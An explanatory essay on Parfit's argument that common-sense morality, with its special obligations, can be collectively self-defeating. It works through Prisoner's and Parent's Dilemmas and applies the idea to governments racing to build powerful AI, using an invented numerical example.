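# Collective self-defeat of agent-relative morality in races to build powerful AI

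## Special obligations, agent-relative aims and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In arms races and, more recently, in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), governments that each do right by their own citizens may together make all of those citizens less safe. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that such cases are a problem for moral theory. Under ordinary morality, parents should favour their children and governments should favour their citizens. Parfit argued that in some situations, if they all do this successfully, all their children or citizens end up worse off than if none of them had. He called a morality with this feature directly collectively self-defeating, and he concluded that ordinary morality has the feature and ought to change.

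The argument goes back to two works by Parfit. *Prudence, morality, and the prisoner's dilemma* (1979) is the text of a 1978 lecture to the British Academy, and *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) is a short article in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The full version is in Chapters 2 to 5 of *Reasons and Persons*, where he defines self-defeat, discusses the mistakes people make about what they do together, applies the charge of self-defeat to ordinary morality and proposes a revision. Critics had worried that impartial theories, which count everybody's good equally, might defeat themselves. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, counts the conclusion that ordinary morality runs the greater risk among Parfit's most interesting results.

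A race to build powerful AI is a competition to be first with systems that can do most of the intellectual work of skilled people, and then to stay ahead. In late 2026 the leading competitors are American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese rivals such as Moonshot and Alibaba. The governments of the United States and China also have a stake in the result, since the country that leads may gain economic and military power over the other. Racing may make AI less safe because safety work takes time. A company has to test whether a new system behaves as intended and fix it if it doesn't. If it spends another three months on that work, its rivals have three months to catch up or pull ahead. If a badly tested system then does serious harm, the harm may spread beyond the country that built it. In simplified form, each party can either race, which means developing powerful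 AI as fast as it can, or restrain itself, which means accepting a slower and safer pace.

### Special obligations

A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people because of a relation to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts these duties with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. Suppose a woman in a bar knows that somebody has poisoned the drink of the stranger beside her. She has a natural duty to warn the stranger, as would anybody else who knew and could speak up, simply because the stranger is a person. But if she has promised a friend to remind him, whenever he starts to drink, that he has given up alcohol for Lent, she has a special obligation to do so. A bystander who knew the same facts but had made no promise would not have this duty.

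Most people think that many relations besides promising create special obligations. Parfit's list includes relations to children, parents, friends, pupils, patients, clients, fellow citizens and the people whom one represents, so it covers governments as well as families. He calls the ordinary view that consists largely of such obligations common-sense morality, or M. In this literature, an agent is whoever acts, whether a person, a company or a government, and an agent's own people are those to whom the agent has special obligations.

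M gives priority to an agent's own people over strangers, but the priority is limited. In Parfit's example, a parent ought not to save her child from a cut or a bruise when she could save a stranger's life instead, but she ought to save her child from some harm rather than save a stranger from a somewhat greater harm. Parfit doesn't specify how much greater the stranger's harm must be to outweigh the priority. His argument requires only that the priority be more than a tie-breaker, so that M sometimes requires people to do the smaller good for their own. M would presumably forbid a government to let thousands of foreigners die in order to spare its citizens a small tax, but would presumably allow it to pay for hospitals at home even if the money would do somewhat more good abroad.

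### Agent-relative and agent-neutral aims

Every moral theory includes the aim of acting rightly. Parfit calls this aim formal and sets it aside, because theories differ in their substantive aims, the particular things people should achieve, do or avoid. He calls these theory-given aims. A theory is agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims.

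For example, one theory might give all of us the aim that there be less coercion in the world. Someone who accepts it may have to coerce one person to stop several others from coercing people. Another theory might give each of us the aim of not coercing anyone ourselves, which makes the same act wrong even though it would leave less coercion overall. The second theory gives each person a different aim, although the same sentence states it for everyone. I can achieve mine while you fail to achieve yours, because each aim concerns only that person's own conduct.

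The philosopher Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies the distinction to reasons instead of aims. A reason is agent-relative if its general form has to mention the person who has it. Anyone has a reason to do an act that would reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world. If an act would be in Jones's own interest, Jones has a reason to do it, but Smith may have an equally good reason to want it not to happen. Both kinds of reason can support the same act. If Mary would enjoy a good dinner, Peter and Paul each have a reason to buy her one, and if only Peter is her friend, he has a further reason that Paul lacks. Philosophers have drawn this distinction in several conflicting ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011). The version about aims is enough for Parfit's argument.

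Aims differ in another respect too. Some concern what happens and others concern what we do. Parfit puts the two distinctions together in a table of examples:

| | Aims about what happens | Aims about what we do |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-neutral** | that children do not starve | that parents care for their own children |
| **Agent-relative** | that my children do not starve | that I care for my children |

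The difference between the columns matters when somebody else acts in the agent's place. A neighbour who feeds a man's children while he is away achieves for him his aim that they do not starve. She cannot achieve for him the aim that he care for them, though she can help him do it, for instance by lending him money. Parfit thinks that when it comes to protecting a child from harm, a parent's aim should be the one about what happens. If another person had a better chance of saving the child, a parent who insisted on making the attempt herself would be acting wrongly. A government's duty to keep its citizens safe seems to be of the same sort, since they are just as safe if a foreign government prevents a disaster.

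Parfit's argument also involves two rivals of M. The self-interest theory, or S, is a theory of rationality on which each person should do what is best for himself or herself. Consequentialism, or C, is a moral theory on which everyone should do whatever would make the outcome best. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates C from M. Someone can give x units of good to a friend or x + 1 units to a complete stranger, with no other effects on the friendship or anything else. She should help the stranger according to C, but the friend according to M. A consequentialist can still recommend looking after one's friends as a rule, since people usually know best what their friends need and are well placed to provide it, but not when a stranger would gain more.

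C is agent-neutral. M is mostly agent-relative. S is also agent-relative, because it gives me the aim that my life go well and you the aim that yours does. A devoted parent resembles an egoist in this one respect, because each has an aim that most other people do not share.

### The dilemma for two

The Prisoner's Dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, pursued game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. He often gets credit for the name too, but according to a newer version of the same entry, it first appeared in print in a 1957 work by Luce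 and Raiffa.

In Parfit's telling, the police question two people separately about a crime they committed together. Each can confess or keep silent, and the sentences are these:

| | B confesses | B keeps silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A confesses** | A gets 10 years, B gets 10 years | A goes free, B gets 12 years |
| **A keeps silent** | A gets 12 years, B goes free | A gets 2 years, B gets 2 years |

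A does not know what B will do, but confessing saves him two years either way. If B confesses, A gets 10 years by confessing and 12 by keeping silent. If B keeps silent, A goes free by confessing and gets 2 years by keeping silent. Game theorists say that one choice strictly dominates another when it is better for the chooser whatever the other party does, and here confessing strictly dominates silence. B can reason the same way, so both confess and each serves 10 years. Each would have served only 2 if both had kept silent.

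The dilemma arises whenever each party ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the prisoners, regardless of the exact prison sentences or the size of the gaps between outcomes. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". Each party's best outcome is to defect alone, followed by both cooperating, then both defecting, and finally cooperating alone. The rankings don't have to reflect selfish wishes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who individually and rationally pursue goals of any kind may all have less success than if they had not done so.

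The reasoning requires that A's choice have no effect on B's. If B would make the same choice as A, then A would be choosing between 2 years and 10, and silence would be better even for a selfish prisoner. Parfit therefore doubts that true two-person dilemmas are common. In ordinary life, people can usually see what the other has done and respond to it later, and someone who expects a response has a reason to cooperate that A and B lack.

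### The dilemma for many

Parfit thinks that dilemmas with many people, by contrast, are very common. In a large group, one person's choice is very unlikely to change what most of the others do, so the dilemma can arise without anyone keeping people apart. A group faces such a dilemma when it is certain that everyone will be worse off if each, rather than none, does what is better for himself. In one of his examples, each commuter goes faster by car than by bus, but when all drive, each goes more slowly than if all had taken the bus. In another, people have overfished a sea, and it can be better for each fisherman to try to catch more, but worse for each if all of them do.

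Some invented figures show how both halves of that can be true. Ten boats fish the same sea. A boat that takes an extra tonne this season has one more tonne to sell, but those fish can no longer breed, so every boat, including that one, loses a fifth of a tonne from later catches. The boat that took the extra tonne ends up four-fifths of a tonne better off than if it had held back. This holds whatever the other nine do, because their fishing reduces its later catches by the same amount whether or not it takes the extra tonne. Taking more is therefore the dominant choice. But if all ten take the extra tonne, each gains one tonne and loses two from later catches, so each ends up a tonne worse off than if all had held back.

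Let *g* be what a boat gains from the extra catch, *c* the later loss that one boat's extra catch imposes on every boat, and *n* the number of boats. Taking more is dominant for each owner if *g* is greater than *c*. If *nc* is greater than *g*, every owner is worse off when all take more than when none do. Both conditions are easier to meet at once as the number of boats grows, because each owner bears a smaller share of the damage he does.

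The fishermen in this story need not be selfish, though it is usually told that way. As Parfit remarks, few people are purely self-interested, and in most of these cases the same thing happens if each person does what is better for his family or those he loves. If each of the ten owners wants the extra tonne only to feed his children, his children will still have four-fifths of a tonne more if he takes it, whatever the other owners do, and a tonne less if all the owners take it than if none does. But in taking it, all ten owners are now following M.

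Parfit extends the point to governments. Most governments believe that they ought to give priority to the interests of their own citizens, but he holds that there are several ways in which all their citizens can end up worse off if every government does this. He thinks the problem comes from giving priority, whether to oneself or to others.

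## How a morality that everyone follows can defeat its own aims

In Parfit's sense, people successfully follow a theory when they do whichever available act best achieves the aims the theory gives them. Nobody who does this has been careless or weak-willed. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if all the members of a group successfully follow it, each member's theory-given aims will be worse achieved than if none of them had. The group may be two parents or all the world's governments, and need not include everyone alive.

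The definition compares only two situations, one in which everybody follows the theory and one in which nobody does. A theory is self-defeating only if every member's aims are worse achieved in the first situation than in the second. If universal obedience made things worse for my children but better for yours, the theory would not be self-defeating.

Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, interprets theory-given aims as a theory's standard for ranking outcomes. This is because Parfit allows that someone's aims may be better achieved when that person isn't trying to follow the theory. On this reading, we can judge how well a parent's aims have been achieved by what has happened to the child, whatever the parent intended.

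### Direct and indirect self-defeat

A theory can also defeat itself indirectly, when people achieve their aims less well because they try to achieve them. On the usual distinction, which Adams (1989) draws in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, self-defeat is direct if it results from doing what the theory recommends, and indirect if it results from trying to do so or from being disposed to.

Parfit's best-known example of indirect self-defeat concerns the self-interest theory, S. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He promises her a large reward if she takes him home. But he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. Once he was home, paying her would be worse for him, so he would not pay. She can see this and leaves him there. He is stranded because of his disposition, even though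 he made no bad choices. He would have done better, even in selfish terms, if he had been someone who kept his promises.

Consequentialism (C) may be indirectly self-defeating for a group. Parfit imagines a world of "pure do-gooders", who always try to make the outcome as good as possible. Most human happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as those involved in loving particular people and working well, and pure do-gooders would have to suppress many of these desires. Their world might be less happy than ours could be, even if each of their acts was the best available. Parfit does not count this against C, because C implies that people ought not to become pure do-gooders if that would make the outcome worse.

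Fullhart adds that indirect self-defeat can come from ignorance. Someone who tries to calculate the best consequences each time may do worse than someone who relies on rules of thumb, because the calculations go wrong more often than the rules do. Direct self-defeat, by contrast, can happen to people who know all the relevant facts and reason perfectly. If a government makes its citizens less safe because it has misjudged a rival, better intelligence might have prevented the mistake. In direct self-defeat, every government has correctly judged which policy is better for its own citizens, so better intelligence would not change the outcome.

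### Why shared aims cannot defeat themselves directly

Parfit's word "certain" is there for a reason. He first considers a definition without it, on which a theory defeats itself whenever universal obedience turns out worse than universal disobedience, and he rejects that definition because of cases like this one, in which A and B each choose among three acts:

| | B does 1 | B does 2 | B does 3 |
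|---|---|---|---|
| **A does 1** | Third-best | Bad | Bad |
| **A does 2** | Bad | Second-best | Equal-best |
| **A does 3** | Bad | Equal-best | Bad |

Suppose both do 1. Given what B has done, A would have made the outcome worse by doing anything else, and the same is true of B, so both have successfully followed C. Now suppose both do 2. Either could have improved the outcome by doing 3 instead, so neither has followed C, yet the outcome is better than if both had done 1. On the definition without "certain", C would be self-defeating here. But A and B would also have followed C if one had done 2 and the other 3, which gives one of the best outcomes. Because C does not determine which of these things they do, Parfit concludes that it is indeterminate in such cases, which is a lesser fault.

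Fullhart gives a more lifelike example of the same fault. Two surgeons, Slice and Patch, can save a dying patient only if they operate together, and if just one of them arrives, he will cruelly raise her hopes for nothing. Each is going to stay at home with a child who has flu, whatever the other does, and each knows this about the other. By staying at home, each does the best he can given what the other does, but the patient dies. Fullhart calls a theory "possibly directly self-defeating" if people can follow it and still end up with less than they could have had. Parfit objects that in some cases people who follow common-sense morality, M, are certain to end up with less.

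He can show that no such charge will ever hold against C. Suppose that the acts of a group together produce the best outcome open to them. Then no member could have made the outcome better by acting differently, so every member has successfully followed C. One way for everybody to follow C therefore always produces the best outcome, and it can never be certain that following C will make things worse. The proof does not depend on which outcomes are best. A version of C that gave weight to equality or deception as well as happiness would be just as safe from the charge, provided that it ranked outcomes in the same order for everyone.

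Agent-relative theories fail to meet that proviso. If my aim is that my children do well and yours is that your children do well, there may be no outcome that is best by both aims, and in that case the proof does not apply. This is why Parfit refers to the aims "of each" in his definition for these theories.

Self-defeat depends on a difference in aims, which can arise within one person's life. Fullhart borrows the case of a Russian nobleman who is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign away $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to make the donation he can make then, whatever he does at the other age. If he makes both, they cancel out, and at both ages he would rather have made neither. A theory on which people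 should always do what best serves their present aims is therefore directly self-defeating for a single person. S is not, because it gives him the same aim at both ages, that his life as a whole go well.

### The three conditions

According to Parfit, the simplest cases of direct collective self-defeat may occur when

- the theory gives different agents different aims,
- how well each agent's aims fare depends partly on what the others do, and
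- what each agent does will not affect what the others do.

If my children's welfare depended only on my own acts, I would do the best for them by following M, and no other parent could make the outcome worse for them by following it too.

The third condition matters for the same reason as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If another parent will copy whatever I do, helping her child may be the best thing I can do for my own, and M would recommend it. Parfit mentions nations and business corporations as cases where there may be too few parties for their choices to be independent, so it is an open question whether states and AI companies meet this condition.

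Even when all three conditions hold, M defeats its own aims only if each agent can do something for his own people and more for the other agents' people, or for everyone's taken together. If two parents could each help their own child a great deal and the other's child only slightly, they would achieve M's aims by following it.

### The Parent's Dilemmas

Parfit's central examples are three cases in which two parents cannot communicate, so neither can influence the other's choice. In the first, each child faces two harms, a lesser one (say, a broken wrist) and a greater one (say, a broken leg). Each parent can save either her own child from the lesser harm or the other parent's child from the greater one.

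| | B protects B's child | B protects A's child |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects A's child** | Both children suffer the greater harm | A's child suffers neither harm, B's suffers both |
| **A protects B's child** | A's child suffers both harms, B's suffers neither | Both children suffer the lesser harm |

A spares her own child a broken wrist by protecting him, whatever B does. Since a broken leg is only somewhat worse than a broken wrist, M's priority for one's own children applies, and she ought to protect him. B ought to protect his child for the same reason. Both do, and both children break a leg. If both parents had violated M, each child would have had nothing worse than a broken wrist.

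The second case replaces harms with benefits. Each parent can benefit her own child, or benefit the other's child somewhat more.

| | B benefits B's child | B benefits A's child |
|---|---|---|
| **A benefits A's child** | Third-best for both children | Best for A's child, worst for B's |
| **A benefits B's child** | Worst for A's child, best for B's | Second-best for both children |

In both cases the parents' aims concern what happens to the children. A defender of M might reply that parental duty is about what parents do. Parfit agrees that this is true of some benefits, and his third case is about them. Each parent can either put herself in a position to give her child some benefit, or put the other parent in a position to give his child a somewhat greater one. For example, she might free one of her own afternoons to teach her daughter to read, or free two of the other parent's afternoons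 so that he can teach his son.

| | B enables B | B enables A |
|---|---|---|
| **A enables A** | Each can give his or her child some benefit | A can benefit A's child most, B can benefit B's child least |
| **A enables B** | A can benefit A's child least, B can benefit B's child most | Each can give his or her child more |

B cannot teach A's daughter on A's behalf, but he can make it easier or harder for A to teach her. This is enough for M to defeat its own aims, because each parent has only one afternoon for teaching if both follow M, but two if neither does.

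The same can happen with a prohibition. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-relative consequentialism and collective self-defeat*, discusses a case from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Charlie and Debbie have a powerful desire to kill, and each will kill three children unless treated with a drug. Each has one dose. Each would kill one fewer child after taking their own dose, or two fewer after taking the other's. If morality gives each the aim of not killing, each should take their own dose, because they will then kill one fewer child whatever the other does. But if both do this, they kill two children each, whereas they would have killed one each if they had swapped doses. So a morality of strict rules about one's own conduct, without any favouritism, can also be directly self-defeating. Parfit makes the general point that the problem can arise wherever people have different duties and could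 each help others to carry out more of theirs.

In Parfit's most extreme example, two strangers each have four children, and all eight are in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live. If both save the other's, six do. But if the one child of his own that each parent can save is the one the other parent can't, each ends up with one more living child by saving his own. He has one instead of none if the other parent does the same, and four instead of three if the other does not. Parfit uses the case mainly to make a point about love. Parents who love their children may find it impossible to let one die to save three of a stranger's, and he thinks it better on the whole that parents are like that, even though in this case four more children die as a result.

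Pairs of parents rarely face such choices, but Parfit thinks that large groups often do. For instance, all their children might benefit from a public good, which is an outcome that benefits people whether or not they helped to produce it. A parent who does not contribute can spend the money, time or energy he saves on his own children alone. But if no parent contributes, none of the children get the public good.

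His overfished lake works in this way only if M requires each parent to fish without restraint. In *A Better World*, Preston-Roedder (2014) states the requirement more carefully than Parfit does. On his version, parents must do what promotes their children's flourishing, as long as this violates nobody's rights and does not demand certain kinds of personal sacrifice. He leaves open whether, with these limits, the requirement would still have everyone overfish the lake. If fishing hard violated other families' rights, M would forbid it and so would not defeat itself.

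### Lawyers and governments

An example that Parfit calls the Prisoner's Lawyer's Dilemma connects these family cases to politics. Suppose that the two prisoners from the original dilemma have lawyers who choose for them, and that each lawyer ought to give priority to his own client. Confessing is still the dominant choice for each client, so both lawyers choose it, and both clients serve 10 years when they could have served 2. Even if the lawyers are entirely unselfish, their duties conflict because their clients' interests do.

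Governments can face dilemmas in the same way. If a policy benefits each nation that adopts it but leaves all of them worse off when all adopt it, then governments with a duty to put their own citizens first will each have a duty to adopt it. Parfit therefore thought that all citizens might lose if every government favoured its own.

Adams doubts that the lawyers' case is so simple. A lawyer has a special duty to look after her client's interests, but largely because she has a more basic duty to keep faith with the client, and she also has to respect the client's autonomy. So it isn't obvious that she always better achieves the aims morality gives her when the client spends less time in prison, since that may depend on how she represents the client. A similar doubt could apply to a government, if part of what it owes its citizens is to do what they elected it to do. This doubt doesn't refute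 the argument, because the teaching parents and the two killers show that aims about one's own conduct can also be collectively self-defeating. But the argument would still need to explain how governments that all kept faith with their voters would make it harder for one another to do so. It applies more easily to an aim such as keeping citizens safe from a disaster, which concerns only what happens to them.

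### Five governments in a race

A small numerical example shows exactly when a race has this structure. The figures are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what is at stake in any actual race.

Five governments each choose whether to race to build powerful AI or to restrain themselves. Each country that races brings its own people a benefit of 2.5, in some unit of welfare. It also makes an AI disaster more likely, and this costs the people of every country 1, including its own. No government's choice affects another's. The welfare of a government's own people then depends on its choice and on how many of the others race:

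| Other governments racing | Own people if it restrains itself | Own people if it races |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1.5 |
| **1** | −1 | 0.5 |
| **2** | −2 | −0.5 |
| **3** | −3 | −1.5 |
| **4** | −4 | −2.5 |

In every row, racing is better by 1.5 for the government's own people. It brings them a benefit of 2.5 and a harm of 1, and the other racers do them the same harm either way. So a government that cares only for its own people should race. But when all five race, each people ends up at −2.5, when it would have been at 0 if none had raced.

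The general condition has the same form as it had for the fishing boats. Let *n* be the number of governments, *b* the benefit that a racing government brings its own people, and *d* the cost that each racing government imposes on every people. By racing, a government changes its own people's welfare by *b* − *d*, however many others race, and if all race, each people ends up at *b* − *nd* instead of 0. Self-defeat therefore occurs when

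*d* < *b* < *nd*.

The example meets this condition because the benefit, 2.5, lies between 1 and 5. If the benefit were 0.8, racing would harm the racer's own people even when nobody else raced, so a government that followed M would have no reason to race. If the benefit were 6, everybody would gain when everybody raced.

The example also shows how partial M must be for the race to be a case of self-defeat. A government that races gains 1.5 for its own people and reduces the welfare of the other four peoples by 4 in total. If it counted everyone's welfare equally, it would restrain itself whenever *b* is less than *nd*, which covers every case in which universal racing leaves everyone worse off. This is the arithmetical version of the proof that C cannot defeat itself directly. A government that gives foreigners some weight will favour racing only if it counts a unit of its own people's welfare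 as worth more than 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7, units of theirs. With a weaker priority, M would favour restraint, and this race would not be a case of self-defeat. If the benefit were 4, a racing government would gain 3 for its own people while the others still lost 4, and a weight of a little over 1.3 would be enough.

Whether more racers make matters worse depends on what stays fixed as their number grows. Suppose first that *b* and *d* stay at 2.5 and 1. With two governments, each people gains 0.5 when both race, so there is no self-defeat. When all race, each people loses 0.5 with three governments, 2.5 with five and 7.5 with ten. Racing still leaves a government's own people 1.5 better off than restraint would, but every new racer makes the result worse by 1 for each people. A government also needs to give its own people a stronger priority to justify racing, because it harms more foreigners.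 With ten governments, each racer gains 1.5 for its own people and harms the others by 9 in total, so the weight it gives its own people has to be more than 6.

Now suppose instead that each racer does a fixed total harm of 5, which the countries share equally. With two countries, each bears 2.5, and a government gains nothing for its people by racing. With five it gains 1.5, as before, and with ten it gains 2. If all race, each people ends up at −2.5 however many countries there are, so extra countries make racing more tempting without making the shared result worse. A paper co-written by Michael Kirley, of the University of Melbourne, makes a related point about public goods. In experiments, enlarging the group has sometimes increased cooperation, sometimes reduced it and sometimes done neither. The paper shows mathematically that what individuals get from contributing and what the group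 gets cannot both stay constant as the group grows. In an AI race, the first version fits a danger that would threaten an additional country without threatening the rest any less, such as software that spreads everywhere, while the second fits a loss of fixed size that the countries divide among them.

### The aim of being first

These figures all measure how well off people are, but governments in a race may also want to win it. If each government wants only for its own country to be first, the race cannot be self-defeating in Parfit's sense, because only one country can be first. If one country would lead when nobody races and another when everybody does, universal racing sets back the first government's aim and advances the second's. If the same country would lead either way, racing makes no difference to whether any government achieves its aim.

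This remains true when we consider each country's chance of coming first. If five evenly matched countries all race, each has a one-in-five chance, and the same is true if they all go slowly. As long as some country is certain to come first, the chances add up to one, so they cannot all fall together. They could all fall only if the race might end without a winner, for instance in a disaster that left no country able to lead.

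Racers cannot all fall in rank, so any loss they share must be in something else. In the usual account of the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Parfit describes it, two powers that both develop new weapons remain equal, as they would have been if neither had, but at great expense and with the insecurity of continued competition. A government that wants to lead in AI because it expects the leader's citizens to be safer has a further aim, its citizens' safety, and all the governments can fail in that aim at once.

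## Whether self-defeat counts against a moral theory

Even if governments make all their citizens less safe by each protecting its own, it doesn't yet follow that the morality they acted on is mistaken. Fullhart illustrates this gap with a story about a commune. Its founder argues that each member, as an individual, will do most for everyone's freedom and flourishing by following his plan. A rival shows that the group would do much better if everybody followed a different plan. The founder agrees, but his reply doesn't satisfy the other members. He says he never claimed that they should all follow his plan, only that each of them should.

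Parfit thinks that this is a good answer if the plan is a theory of self-interest and a bad one if it is a morality. His argument against common-sense morality, M, needs four premises:

1. In some situations M is directly collectively self-defeating.
2. It matters whether people achieve the aims that M gives them, and not only whether they avoid acting wrongly.
3. A morality is a collective code, an answer to the question "How should we all act?"
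4. An acceptable answer to that question cannot be directly collectively self-defeating.

He concludes that M is mistaken in these situations and that we ought to revise it.

### Why the self-interest theory survives

The self-interest theory, S, is collectively self-defeating too, since two prisoners who both follow it serve 10 years each instead of 2. Many philosophers have inferred from this that morality beats self-interest even in self-interested terms. Parfit rejects the inference. He imagines a group of egoists and a group of cooperators who face the same dilemmas. The cooperators point out that they are better off. The egoists reply that each cooperator is doing what is worse for himself, and is merely lucky to live among others who do the same.

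Parfit thinks both groups are right. A prisoner who keeps silent adds two years to his own sentence and takes ten off the other's. If both keep silent, each does worse for himself than he could have, but together they do better for each. S gives each person an aim about what happens, whoever brings it about, so the silent prisoners do better in S's terms.

According to Parfit, S still does not fail in its own terms because it is universal but not collective. It applies to everyone, but it does not imply that a group will do well if all its members follow it. Adams compares a believer in S to an investment adviser or a sports coach, who doesn't promise that her advice will still work if everyone else takes it. Self-interested people choosing a code to teach in schools would choose some version of morality, but that is no objection to S as advice for one person.

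This defence does not show that S is true, since, as Parfit remarks, many bad theories do not condemn themselves. The same defence is also available to the theory that people should always do what best serves their present aims, which led the Russian nobleman to make both of his donations. A believer in S may reject that theory as self-defeating, but its defenders can reply that it concerns only what to do at each time, just as S concerns only what each person should do. Whether the defence succeeds therefore depends on what a theory is supposed to be about.

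Adams suspects that self-defeat is a more serious problem for S than this suggests. S makes a claim about character as well as acts: the most rational disposition is never to deny oneself. The driver whom a stranger left in the desert had that disposition. Parfit excuses S because it also implies that the driver should get rid of the disposition if he can. But if he can't, he is as rational as S allows anyone to be, and he is worse off because of it. Adams thinks this counts strongly against S if failure to achieve theory-given aims matters at all. He expects Parfit to answer that only the consequences of acts count, but he finds that answer questionable, since we judge people's dispositions as well as their acts. He also thinks that because consequentialism, C, is indirectly self-defeating, it might need features that are less acceptable in a moral theory than direct collective self-defeat.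 If he is right, self-defeat is a problem for S, and perhaps C, as well as for M.

### Acting rightly and achieving one's aims

A parent who believes M might say that it is a pity when all the children do worse, but that the parents could have prevented this only by failing to put their own children first, which would have been wrong. Parfit agrees that M is not *formally* self-defeating, because people who follow M never do what M forbids. But M is *substantively* self-defeating, because the children are worse off, and this may be evidence that M is mistaken about what is wrong. If M is mistaken, the parents would have done nothing wrong by saving each other's children. The parent's defence assumes that M is correct, which is the point in dispute.

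It would succeed if nothing mattered except avoiding wrongdoing. Parfit allows that this may be true of some duties. We may think that people should try to keep trivial promises, but that nothing is lost if they fail through no fault of their own. But a child's broken leg matters whether or not anyone is to blame, and this is partly why parents have a duty to prevent it. Without such reasons, he writes, M would be like "a set of pointless rules, intended merely to test our obedience". A government's duty to protect its citizens from disaster is even harder to see as pointless, since citizens want safety far more than a government that has done no wrong.

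Parfit objects to M only when it leads every parent to do worse by his or her own aim. A defender of M may still accuse him of assuming consequentialism, since he seems to be complaining that M makes the outcome worse. But suppose that a mother can give her daughter one reading lesson or the neighbour's son two. Under M she should teach her daughter. A consequentialist might object that fewer lessons take place. Parfit does not count this as self-defeat, because the mother has done better by her own aim. When everyone does worse by their own aims, people can regret the result without being impartial. Two selfish prisoners, for example, will both regret that they both confessed.

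Parfit does not use the argument from self-defeat to support a wholly agent-neutral morality, on which everyone would promote everyone's aims, because only most people, not all, would achieve their own aims better if everyone followed it. He likens the exceptions to the rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and attendants and would lose nothing if nobody helped strangers in distress.

### Morality as a collective code

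Parfit argues that, on most views of what morality is, a morality has to succeed for the group, so M cannot be defended in the same way as S, on the grounds that it succeeds person by person. Kantians hold that each person should act only as he could rationally will everyone to act. A parent in a Parent's Dilemma could not rationally will that all parents favour their own children, because his own child would suffer. Constructivists hold that a morality is something a society creates, or that its members would rationally agree to live by. Parfit thinks they too must reject any principles that are directly collectively self-defeating.

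Parfit returned to the argument in *On What Matters* (2011), and Mark Budolfson discusses this later version in a paper in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024). On Parfit's view, egoists can still dismiss the charge of self-defeat because egoism is about individual rationality. But moral principles, he argues, are meant to settle what all of us ought to do, so they fail if they are self-defeating for all of us. According to Budolfson, Parfit claims that this standard follows from the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism, and contractualism, which bases right and wrong on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

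Agreement among such different theories would be impressive, but on all of them morality is impartial at some level. Someone might instead think that a father's duty comes directly from his being this child's father, not from a code that it would be good for fathers in general to have. Parfit admits that some believers in M have no view about the nature of moral reasoning, and he offers them a separate argument. If the parents in a Parent's Dilemma could talk, M itself would require each to promise not to favour his or her own child, on condition that the other promises the same, because making that promise is the best thing each can do for that child. So, he says, M in a sense requires us to accept a revised version of itself.

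This argument proves less than Parfit needs. Two selfish prisoners would also promise to keep silent if they could make a binding promise, but he doesn't infer that S requires them to keep silent when they can't. Similarly, a buyer who would sign a contract doesn't owe the price if there is no contract. Only the premise that morality is a collective code still separates M from S.

Fullhart raises two difficulties for that premise. First, if morality is by its nature a collective code, the duty to favour one's own children may be some other kind of requirement, not a moral one. An argument about what a morality has to be like would then not apply to that duty. Second, even if the duty is moral and Parfit is right about it, people must still decide what to do all things considered, and morality is one consideration among others. Parfit argues separately that moral reasons can outweigh self-interest,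 but he does not claim that they do so because morality is collectively successful.

### The effects of what people do together

Parfit has a further objection to M that does not rest on the collective-code premise. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If an act can be wrong only because of its own separate effects, neither X nor Y has acted wrongly, since the man would have died even if one of them had not fired. That is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He limits the set to the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without this limit, the set could include an uninvolved person, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and that person had all acted differently.

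According to Parfit, people who follow M in a Parent's Dilemma make a similar mistake. Each considers how her own act will affect her own child and ignores how the parents' acts together will affect all the children. He thinks even someone who rejects both C and the collective-code premise has to admit this.

The comparison is not as close as he suggests. In the shooting, the separate effects of each act don't explain why it is wrong, so something else must. That could be the effects of the acts as a set, but it could also be the intention to kill. In a Parent's Dilemma, each act has obvious effects of its own, sparing one child a broken wrist and leaving the other with a broken leg. M's verdict that the parent acts rightly already takes both into account. The shooting shows that the effects of sets of acts sometimes count, but not that they outweigh a special obligation when the two conflict.

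The philosopher Frank Jackson argues in *Group Morality* (1987) that what a group ought to do can differ from what each of its members ought to do. In one of his examples, which Budolfson discusses, all the drivers on a busy road are travelling at 80 kilometres an hour and would be safer if they all travelled at 60. But if one driver slowed to 60, the others would overtake dangerously. Each driver therefore ought to stay at 80, although the drivers together ought to be doing 60. Budolfson objects that each driver could slow down slightly, and that if all kept doing so, the traffic would slow safely to 60. He still thinks Jackson's conclusion is correct, but that other examples support it better.

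Parfit accepts a conclusion of this kind. He holds that if each person made the outcome as good as they could, given what the others did, but together they could have made it better, then each acted rightly, though they may have acted wrongly as a group. This is a problem for his objection to M, because if a group can act wrongly while every member acts rightly, he needs a further argument to show that any one parent was wrong to protect her own child.

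### Whether a self-defeating theory can guide anyone

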